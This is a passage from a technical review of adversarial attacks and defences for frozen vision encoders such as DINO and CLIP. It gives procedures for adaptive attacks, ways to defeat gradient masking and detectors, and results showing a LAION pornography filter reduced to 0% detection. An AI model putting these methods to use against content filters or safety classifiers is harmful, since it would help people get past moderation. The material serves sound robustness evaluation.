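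In the linear-head ranking, the robust ConvNeXt-B averaged only 11%, even with clean images included, while DeiT-S, a much smaller robust transformer, came first. Every configuration had the same 140 minutes for tuning its training settings, so the larger encoders had time for fewer trials. ConvNeXt-B's low average may reflect poor tuning rather than poor features.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends fine-tuning a robust encoder with a different loss from the one used in its pretraining, if there is enough compute for fifty epochs. On five of the six datasets, the best model built on a robust encoder was fine-tuned with a different loss. But all five robust encoders were pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant using TRADES, which did better overall. The results therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from switching and how much from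 TRADES itself.

### Similarity, segmentation and content filters

Robust encoders can also help with tasks that compare images. Croce and colleagues tested this on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two images looked more like a third. The model compares the features and picks the closer image, so it needs no trained head. Standard DINO agreed with people 90.2% of the time, but only 1.1% of the time when an attacker could change the third image by 4/255. Robust DINO scored 90.9% without the attack and 72.2% with it. The robust ConvNeXt-B version of CLIP, trained with FARE, scored 90.6% and 74.3%.

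The same CLIP encoder's accuracy under attack rose to 85.6% after LoRA training on clean NIGHTS images, so clean fine-tuning did not erase its robustness. By contrast, LoRA training on clean Caltech256 images had left the robust Swin-B with 1.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Croce and colleagues suggest that NIGHTS is easy enough for the model to rely on a few features, which the earlier robust training had made hard to attack.

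It is less clear how well these encoders would work for object detection or segmentation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers only classification because computing attacks during training means each experiment needs about ten times as much compute. FARE trains only the whole-image feature vector, while a segmentation head needs features for individual patches. Those patch features may become more robust as a side effect, but the loss doesn't require it.

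Content filtering is a more practical test, because people have an obvious reason to attack the filter. LAION, which publishes large collections of images and captions, used a shallow head on a standard CLIP encoder to remove about 176 million images from one of its datasets. The head recognised 99.6% of pornographic test images. When Croce and colleagues attacked the encoder at 8/255 without using the head, this fell to 28.2%. When they used the head as well, it fell to 0%.

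They then built a simple filter on the robust ConvNeXt-B CLIP encoder. It gives each picture the label of the most similar image in a small labelled collection. The filter recognised 98.4% of pornographic images without an attack and 82.8% under the encoder-only attack. It also wrongly flagged 7.8% of safe images, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector. The attacker did not know which labelled images the filter used, so the 82.8% is not a white-box result. An attacker who had the collection could target its safe images directly.

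## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

Rando and colleagues computed most of their test attacks before adding a defence, so their results don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who knows about them. Measuring that requires attacking the defended model, which is easy to do badly.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen more. The defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks on almost all of them, but Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of all thirteen using only known techniques.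 The earlier attacks often failed because the developers had reused them from other defences or chosen an unsuitable loss.

### The procedure

A full test of a defended system goes as follows:

1. Fix the budget ε and the test images, and assume that the attacker has every weight, including those of the head and any detector.
2. Write the whole system as one function from pixels to class scores, including any resizing or compression, and compute every attack through all of it.
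3. Run PGD from random starting points. Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, then add restarts.
4. Run AutoAttack.
5. Run a gradient-free attack, which uses only the system's outputs.
6. Run a feature-level attack, which makes the image's features resemble those of a clean image from another class.
7. Count an image as robust only if the system classifies it correctly before any attack and after every one.

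In the third step, Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps, depending on how long the attack took to settle. For one defence, Tramèr and colleagues found that 200 steps and 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, which they took as a sign that their estimate was close. When accuracy stops falling, it can also mean that the attack is stuck, because PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few steps. Several step sizes are therefore worth trying.

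The gradient-free attack is a check on whether the gradients are misleading. It should normally do less damage than PGD. In tests by Boytsov and colleagues, three ordinary adversarially trained networks scored 42% to 53% under PGD and 53% to 65% under an attack that estimated the gradient from outputs alone. But when they put a small trained image-cleaning network in front of a frozen, undefended ResNet-18, the system scored 88% under PGD and 1% under a gradient-free attack.

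The feature-level attack picks a clean image x_t from another class and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|f(x+\delta)-f(x_t)\|_2^2, \qquad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon .$$

An attack that matches an image's features to those of a clean image from another class suits frozen encoders because the heads and the detector receive only the features. If a dog picture has nearly the same features as a clean cat picture, the ordinary head will classify it as a cat and the detector will probably not flag it. The task-agnostic attack on DINOv2 instead pushes features away from their original direction, which may make them easier to detect.

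Tramèr and colleagues used a version of this attack that matches class scores instead of features. They tested it on a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the scores change. The detector's developers had claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images, or 10% with a more elaborate version of the attack. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. Matching is harder on adversarially trained networks, so this attack may be less useful when the encoder is robust.

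Counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack can lower the result considerably. If 400 of 1,000 images survive PGD and 450 survive a gradient-free attack, but only 320 survive both, robust accuracy is at most 32%, compared with 40% under PGD alone.

### What AutoAttack contains

Poor attack settings had made many defences look better than they were, so Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run without tuning (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020).

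| Attack | How it works | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD-T | The same method, aimed at one wrong class at a time | 9 classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB-T | Searches for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | 9 classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs | One run of 5,000 queries |

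The nine-class task in the ETH Zurich study has only eight wrong classes, so a tester would have to reduce the number of target classes to eight.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22% of the steps. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. This lets it explore the permitted changes with large steps before refining the best candidate with smaller ones.

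APGD-T uses a different kind of loss as well. Let s be the correct class's score and r the highest score of any wrong class. Let a and c be the highest and third-highest scores overall. The basic form, called the difference of logits ratio, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r-s}{a-c} .$$

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss becomes positive when the system makes a mistake. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged but can make cross-entropy useless for an attack. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by a score of 10. The rival then has about 1/22,000 of the correct class's probability, which is enough for projected gradient descent (PGD) to get a gradient. Making the head's weights 20 times as large doesn't change its answers, but it raises the lead to 200 and lowers the ratio to about 10⁻⁸⁷. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so PGD has no direction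 to follow.

This is one of the few ways a linear head can mask gradients without help from the encoder. Croce and Hein found the problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

Changing the attack's loss reduced accuracy more than changing its step-size rule. Over 43 models, average accuracy under attack was 54.84% with the best fixed-step version of PGD, 54.00% with APGD and the same cross-entropy loss, and 48.53% with APGD and the new loss. The main evaluation covered more than 50 models. Nearly all had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their published figures, 13 of them by more than ten points.

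### When AutoAttack is not enough

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test and don't claim that it is the strongest attack. It had already been run on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, and it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any fixed attack, someone could build a defence that stops it without being robust.

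Random components in a defence can make an attack fail, because the gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Attackers usually solve this by averaging the gradient over many draws at every step. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that randomly deletes pixels and then reconstructs the image. Its accuracy was 35% under ordinary PGD and 15% when they averaged each gradient over 40 draws.

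AutoAttack has a version for random systems that averages 20 gradients per step. But Boytsov and colleagues point out that this version leaves out the gradient-free attack, and that the standard version gives only an easily missed warning when it detects randomness. AutoAttack can therefore badly overestimate the robustness of a randomised ensemble. It also relies on a single evaluation to decide whether an attack has worked, a weakness Buntender describes in *AutoAttackFix*, modified code for a 2025 paper on removing attacks with diffusion models. A tester should instead classify each attacked image many times.

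Randomness can also get into a system by accident. If a user leaves a network in training mode, any dropout layers keep switching off random units. Running the same image twice and comparing the scores is a quick way to check for this.

Rounding and other non-differentiable steps block the gradient. To get around this, Athalye and colleagues run the real step when computing the output and replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step barely changes the image, the gradient calculation can ignore it. He and colleagues used a simpler method against a defence that rounds colours to a few levels. They ran their attack from several random starting points and checked after every iteration whether the rounded image still fooled the classifier. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of images at every level of rounding.

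A detector that switches between heads poses a different problem. The class scores come from whichever head the detector selects, so their gradient carries no information about the detector. When the detector's output crosses the 50% threshold, another head's scores replace the current ones. If the system rejects suspicious images instead of switching heads, AutoAttack cannot run on it directly, because a rejection is not a class. APGD-T needs at least four classes, so it can't run on a head that only separates real pictures from generated ones.

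### Test plans for a single head

The main check for an adversarially trained head is to attack it with many more steps than were used in training. The ten-step tests used by Hua and colleagues and by Zhao and Bagchi were too optimistic, since AutoAttack lowered one linear head's accuracy by a further 16 points. It is better to start with 100 steps and several restarts, then run AutoAttack, and repeat both at several budgets. If many gradient entries are exactly zero, the tester should divide the head's scores by 10, 100 and 1,000 and run the attacks again.

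A head trained on one-step attacks needs to be tested against many-step attacks. When Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with FGSM at 8/255, its accuracy under PGD ended near zero. Linear heads on a robust encoder did not collapse this way even at 32/255, but other combinations of head and encoder might.

For a head trained on stored attacks, the tester must recompute the attacks on the final head:

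1. Classify the stored attacked images and report the result separately, as a basic check.
2. Discard the surrogate and run PGD through the encoder and the final head, starting from random points within the budget.
3. Run the other attacks in the procedure on the same system.
4. Add the stored images and any transfer attacks to the final count, provided that they stay within the budget.

Transfer attacks can't replace the second step. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

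Athalye and colleagues tested a fairly close precedent, cascade adversarial training, which trains a whole network partly on many-step attacks computed earlier on another network and partly on new one-step attacks. It had 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.015. PGD adversarial training, which recomputes many-step attacks throughout training, had 47% accuracy at about twice that budget.

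### A test plan for the detector and two heads

An attacker can fool the two-head system through either head, so a loss that covers only one of them will miss some successful attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend a loss that is *consistent*, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a more successful attack. One defence they tested had a classifier and a separate detector for each class. Its developers' attack raised the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes, which wasted perturbation budget because only the detector for the predicted class could reject the image. Targeting one wrong class at a time lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images.

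The same principle gives a suitable loss for the DINO system. Let D be positive when the detector flags an image. For a chosen wrong class t, let m_o be its lead over the next-highest class in the ordinary head, and m_a its lead in the attacked-image head. A lead is negative when another class is ahead. The attacker then maximises

$$L_t = \max\big\{\min(m_o,\,-D),\;\; \min(m_a,\,D)\big\} .$$

The first term is positive when the system treats the image as clean and the ordinary head predicts t. The second is positive when the detector flags the image and the other head predicts t. L_t is therefore positive exactly when the whole system outputs t, the chosen wrong answer.

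The outer maximum makes each PGD step follow whichever route is currently closer to success, even though that route may be the harder one to complete. Running the two terms separately for each of the eight wrong classes is safer, and takes 16 runs per image. The tester then classifies the resulting images with the real system, including its switch, and counts any mistake.

Another test needs less compute because it reuses the stored PGD images. Tramèr and colleagues defeated one detector by searching along the straight line between a clean image and its attacked version. Every point on this line stays within the perturbation budget. In the DINO system, the detector usually accepts the clean image and flags the PGD image, so a binary search can find where its output changes. Near that point, the features may be abnormal enough to trigger the detector but still so similar to clean ones that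 the attacked-image head, which classifies only 0.6% of clean images correctly, gets them wrong. This search needs no gradients, so it would be a sensible first test.

If a defence combines its members by vote or average, the tester should attack the combined scores, then attack the members together with a loss that pushes them all towards the same wrong class. A specialist ensemble failed against such an attack. If the combining rule hides the gradient, as CrossMax does, the tester should compute the attack with a plain average instead, then test the resulting images on the real system.

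### Warning signs

Some results should make a tester suspect that the attack is flawed before crediting the defence. The table lists the main ones and checks for them in the results Rando and colleagues published for six defended systems: three heads trained on stored attacks and three two-head systems.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | ETH Zurich results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images | The attack targets another system or leaves a trace that the head recognises | 4 of 6 systems, for example 99.5% and 96.9% |
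| A transfer attack does more damage than a white-box attack | Masked gradients or a poor white-box attack | No white-box results for these systems |
| A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack | The many-step attack is stuck or doesn't suit the system | 7 of 8 comparisons in the same 4 systems |
| Accuracy rises as ε grows | The attack doesn't make good use of the larger budget | All 4 of these systems under PGD |
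| Accuracy stays well above zero at a very large ε | The attack isn't working | No test above 0.1, where accuracy reached 99.6% |
| Random changes find errors that PGD misses | PGD is following useless gradients | Not tested |

The first sign can't occur if robust accuracy is measured correctly, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. For the last sign, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying at least 100,000 random points within the budget.

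At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The system must give all these grey images the same label, so with nine equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 1/9, or about 11%. Any attack that leaves a higher accuracy has missed adversarial examples that exist. Boytsov and colleagues built models with image-cleaning networks that still had some accuracy under gradient attacks at ε = 1, where the attacker can replace the whole image.

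An unusually large gap between an attack's success rates with two different losses can also reveal a programming error. In one published evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with another standard loss, although the two normally differ by a few percentage points at most. Tramèr and colleagues read the code and found that the attack didn't take the sign of the gradient.

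In the ETH Zurich results, the four systems trained at ε = 0.03 or 0.1 show warning signs. The two trained at ε = 0.001 show none of these signs, and neither has more than 1.1% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03. The first four also show something close to the second sign, since PGD images from ViT-B/16 lower their accuracy much more than PGD images from the encoder they use.

Here, these signs are more likely to come from aiming every attack at an undefended classifier than from gradient masking, which they usually suggest. The gradients through the encoder and a linear head are probably still useful, since PGD lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.0%. Ordinary PGD on the final head may be enough to show how robust the stored-attack defence is, and attacking the two-head system mainly requires a loss that accounts for the switch.

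Rando and colleagues test adversarial training of the head with PGD but report no stronger test, such as AutoAttack. They report no adaptive attack on the other two defences. Their study therefore doesn't establish the robust accuracy of any of the three against an attacker who knows the defence.

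## Weighing robustness against clean accuracy and compute

The defended systems in the ETH Zurich study misclassify more ordinary images than the undefended one. Training the head on stored attacks at ε = 0.03 lowered clean accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%, which means about two and a half times as many mistakes. The detector with two heads lowered clean accuracy to 96.9%, which means about 15% more mistakes than the undefended system. Whether either loss is acceptable depends on how often someone attacks the system.

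### The break-even share of attacked images

Let p be the share of incoming images that an attacker has altered. Suppose that a defence lowers accuracy on clean images by L and raises accuracy on attacked images by G. Overall accuracy changes by pG − (1 − p)L, so the defence pays when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;>\; \frac{L}{G}.$$

For stored-attack training, L is 4.0 points and G is 98.7 points under PGD at ε = 0.03. The ratio is 0.041, so the defence pays once attackers alter more than 3.9% of images. For the detector system, L is 0.4 and G is 99.5, and the break-even share is 0.4%, or one image in 250. (The earlier estimate of one in 160 compared the system with its own ordinary head, which gives a loss of 0.6 points. With 3,600 test images, a difference this small is within the sampling error.)

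Both shares are best cases, because G comes from the attack used to train the defence. The table repeats the calculation for other attacks Rando and colleagues tested.

| Attack | Gain from stored-attack training | Break-even share | Gain from detector system | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 98.7 | 3.9% | 99.5 | 0.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03, from ViT-B/16 | 58.3 | 6.4% | 35.6 | 1.1% |
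| Carlini-Wagner | 86.5 | 4.4% | 5.6 | 6.7% |
| PGD, ε = 0.001 | 2.4 | 62.5% | −0.6 | Never |

The formula weights every mistake equally. If a mistake caused by an attacker does k times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold L/G drops by a factor of k. With k = 10, stored-attack training becomes worthwhile at about 0.4% under PGD at 0.03.

All these gains come from attacks on the undefended classifier. If an attacker knows the defence and reduces G to zero, overall accuracy changes by −(1 − p)L, which is negative for every p below 1. A larger k doesn't make this loss worthwhile, because the defence then prevents no harm.

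The result for a mixture of attackers falls in between. If nine-tenths of the attacks come from people who know the defence, and the defence provides no gain against them, the average gain is a tenth as large. The break-even share under PGD at 0.03 then rises to 29% for stored-attack training and 3.9% for the detector system.

On a robust encoder, the gains are smaller, but they were measured by attacking the finished model. In the four cases that Hua and colleagues measured, training the head adversarially instead of on clean images lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 to 6.1 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 7.4 to 15.9 points. Depending on the case, the adversarially trained head makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than 18% to 30% of inputs are attacked. If mistakes under attack are ten times as harmful, that threshold falls to about 2% to 4%.

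### Clean accuracy on standard and robust encoders

Switching to a robust encoder can also change clean accuracy. In a matched comparison on CIFAR10 using adversarially trained heads, Hua and colleagues found that switching from a standard to a robust encoder raised clean accuracy from 53.0% to 84.4% for ViT-B/16 and from 42.1% to 84.2% for Swin-B. A user who has already decided to train the head adversarially therefore gains both clean accuracy and robustness by switching.

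These results don't settle which encoder is better for a head trained on clean images, because much of the standard encoder's loss comes from the adversarial training. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared frozen encoders of both kinds in this setting on 12 datasets and found that the robust ones often did better on the new task, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. There had been reasons to expect either result. Earlier work had found that encoders with higher ImageNet accuracy usually give better features for new tasks, which favors standard encoders. But robust features contain more of what people can see in a picture. Starting from noise, one can roughly reconstruct an image by searching for pixels that give the same features, which doesn't work well with a standard encoder.

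The effect of adversarial fine-tuning on CLIP's clean accuracy depends on the task. Croce and colleagues found that their robust versions beat the original encoders by 3% to 7% on clean images when judging which pictures look alike. This held for every architecture they tried and for both fine-tuning methods. However, *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that robust CLIP models lost some clean accuracy in zero-shot classification on 13 datasets. This task involves no trained head, because the model compares an image with written class names.

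Neither CLIP comparison uses a linear head, so both are only a rough guide. The user can easily check directly by running the training images through both encoders once, training a linear head on each set of features and comparing clean accuracy.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. They constructed a task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which one strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time. The task also has many weak features that are almost pure noise, with averages shifted slightly towards the correct class.

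Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct class. Averaging them cancels most of the noise and gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift each mean to −0.03, and the averaging classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time under this attack, because 0.06 is far too little to turn +1 into −1.

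No cleverer classifier escapes this. If the strong feature is right with probability q and a classifier has clean accuracy 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,\delta .$$

With q = 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones.

The main reply is that real photographs may not be like this. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that images from different classes in several standard datasets were nearly always more than twice the usual attack budget apart, so the attacker can't make two of them identical. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for those images, and they attributed the trade-off seen in practice to training methods that fail to find it. In the CLIP similarity results, adversarial fine-tuning improved accuracy both with and without an attack,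 which is also a counterexample to a general conflict between accuracy and robustness.

I think the reply is convincing for whole networks but less so for a frozen encoder. An attacker can still make the features of two images match even when the images are far apart in pixels. The head can also only use existing features, much as in the constructed task. If many of the useful ones are easy to change, ignoring them lowers clean accuracy, and the head can't replace them with better ones.

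### Ways to soften the trade-off

The simplest adjustment is the mix of clean and attacked images in training. The head minimises a weighted loss,

$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{clean}} + w\,L_{\text{attacked}} .$$

Rando and colleagues chose between clean and attacked images with equal probability, so w was one half. At w = 1, with no clean images in training, the head trained at ε = 0.03 got only 0.6% of clean images right. They tested no values in between. A weight of one half would suit a system that receives as many attacked images as clean ones, far more attacks than most users expect. If attacks are rarer, a smaller w fits the expected losses better, although the user may want to raise it if mistakes under attack are especially harmful.

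Another option is to train at a smaller ε. Zhao and Bagchi adversarially trained linear heads on the robust Swin-B for Caltech256. Clean accuracy was 87.1% at ε = 2/255, 86.8% at 4/255 and 85.8% at 8/255, then fell to 78.9% at 16/255. Reducing ε from 8/255 to 4/255 therefore raises clean accuracy by only one point for a linear head, compared with almost five for full fine-tuning.

For stored attacks on DINO, a larger training budget doesn't always lower clean accuracy, since the head trained at 0.1 keeps more clean accuracy than the head trained at 0.03. This may be because larger perturbations move the features further from those of clean images, so the head can handle the two groups with less interference between them.

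This makes the head trained at 0.1 more attractive than its lower average under attack suggests. It loses only 2 points of clean accuracy and gets 90.1% under PGD at 0.03, so its break-even share is 2.2%, compared with 3.9% for the head trained at 0.03. The 0.03 head does better overall only when attackers alter more than about 19% of images. This comparison still assumes that the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

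A user can also combine an accurate classifier with a robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average their probabilities with a weight α on the robust classifier:

$$(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{standard}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{robust}}, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

They first make the standard classifier give all its probability to its top class. When the two classifiers disagree, the result depends on the robust classifier's lead, m, which is how much more probability it gives to its own choice than to the standard classifier's choice. The robust classifier wins if

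$$m > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} .$$

At α = 0.8, for example, it needs a lead of more than 0.25. If α were below 0.5, it would need a lead of more than 1, which is impossible, so fooling the standard classifier would be enough to fool the whole system.

The method works because many robust classifiers are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. When the robust classifier gets a clean image wrong, its confidence is usually low, and the standard classifier corrects the error. When it gets an attacked image right, its confidence is usually high enough to outweigh the standard classifier's output. Bai and colleagues widen this difference in confidence with a nonlinear function that has three adjustable parameters, without retraining either classifier.

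On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best single robust model and 0.87 points less robust accuracy. The evaluation used AutoAttack and stronger attacks designed for the mixture. The designed attacks matter because turning the standard classifier's answer into a single certain choice blocks its gradient. By the break-even formula, the single robust model would be right more often only if attackers altered more than 90% of images.

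A mixture of heads on one standard encoder wouldn't have this advantage, because one member must already be robust. The direct way to use the method with frozen encoders is to put one head on a standard encoder and another on a robust one, which roughly doubles the computation for each image. Mixing a clean-trained head with an adversarially trained head on the same robust encoder would avoid the second encoder. But the two heads' clean accuracies differ by only 3 to 6 points in Hua and colleagues' tests, so there is less to gain.

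### Training time

Zhao and Bagchi timed 40 epochs of training on Caltech256 with a Swin-B encoder on one A100 data-centre GPU. The table gives their times in hours. They did not report times for training biases or adapters without attacks.

| Weights trained | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 0.71 | 2.33 | 11.98 |
| Head and biases | – | 3.33 | 12.98 |
| Head and adapters | – | 3.31 | 13.27 |
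| Whole network | 2.26 | 3.86 | 13.50 |

Adversarial training of the head takes almost 17 times as long as ordinary training of the same head. Freezing the encoder saves about an hour and a half whether or not the training uses attacks. This saving is 69% of the time needed to train the full model on clean images, but only 11% of the time needed to train it with PGD attacks.

Most of the training time with PGD goes into the attack steps, which run through the whole encoder even when it is frozen. Each attack step adds about 1.6 hours over the 40 epochs, whether training updates only the linear head or the whole network, and seven steps add about 11.3 hours. Freezing the encoder saves only part of the final update, in which full fine-tuning also computes gradients for the encoder's weights.

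Storing features saves much more time. If nearly all the time goes into the encoder, one pass over the clean training images takes about a minute, since 40 passes take 0.71 hours. Attacking every image once with seven steps takes about 17 minutes. Attacking a fixed model once, storing the clean and attacked features, and training the head on them would therefore take about 19 minutes of encoder time instead of 12 hours.

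Training the head on stored features rules out random cropping and recolouring, and the attacks no longer adapt to the head. With a robust encoder, training on stored clean features alone is better. It takes about a minute of encoder time and loses only 7.4 points of robust accuracy on Caltech256.

A user who wants the extra robustness can replace PGD with FGSM. The number of attack steps falls from seven to one, but the head or network still needs its ordinary update. The saving is therefore fivefold for a linear head, three-and-a-half-fold for full fine-tuning and about fourfold on average. Over the four fine-tuning methods and five datasets that Zhao and Bagchi tested with Swin, FGSM had these effects compared with PGD:

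| Training budget | Change in robust accuracy | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | −0.39 points | +0.35 points |
| 8/255 | −1.39 points | +1.21 points |

PGD training gains about as much accuracy on attacked images as it loses on clean ones. At either budget, it gives more correct answers overall only if attackers alter more than about 47% of images. Under AutoAttack, the average difference in robust accuracy was half a point or less on both datasets.

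Zhao and Bagchi suggest that FGSM works here, though it often fails when a model is trained from scratch, because training fewer weights limits how far the features can change. With a frozen encoder, the features can't change at all. Linear heads trained with FGSM still fell further behind those trained with PGD at large budgets, with robust accuracy of 27.2% compared with 31.1% at 16/255. The directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations differ more as the budget grows, so the likely cause is that FGSM supplies weaker training examples.

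Methods that stabilise FGSM when training from scratch are unnecessary here. One of them, GradAlign, which penalises gradients that change direction within the perturbation budget, raised the average training time by 51% on Caltech256 and left average robust accuracy unchanged. FGSM also makes Robust Linear Initialization more practical, since that method requires two rounds of adversarial training. On Stanford Dogs at 4/255, using FGSM instead of PGD in both rounds cut training time from 749 to 182 minutes, with the same robust accuracy of 64.6%.

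All these timings and comparisons use robust encoders. FGSM would shorten training on a standard encoder too, but even linear heads trained with PGD had almost no robust accuracy there at 8/255.

### Changing the input to the encoder

Other defences that need little compute change the encoder's input and not its weights, and their results depend on what the attacker knows. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) add ten trained vectors to the image patches that enter DINOv2, using only 1,600 training images. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet falls by about half a point on average, and the base model's accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 0.9% to 46.4%. They call this a white-box test, but the attacker has only the public encoder. They acknowledge that an attacker might train vectors similar to the secret ones. The dithering defence by Belousov and colleagues reduces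 each colour channel to three levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels and blurs the result. Clean accuracy falls from 94.9% to 90.8%. At 3/255, accuracy is 79.6% under the strongest attack designed without knowledge of the defence and 77.3% under an attack that includes dithering. The second figure may be too high, because one setting of that attack left even the undefended model with 91.6% accuracy. Diffusion denoising adds noise to the image and removes it with a pretrained image generator. In a separate study, Belousov and colleagues found that strong noise kept accuracy near 80% under attack but lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 80.6%. Weak noise preserved clean accuracy, but the structure invariant attack reduced accuracy to 2.2% without accounting for the denoiser, and attacks that included the denoiser weakened the defence further.
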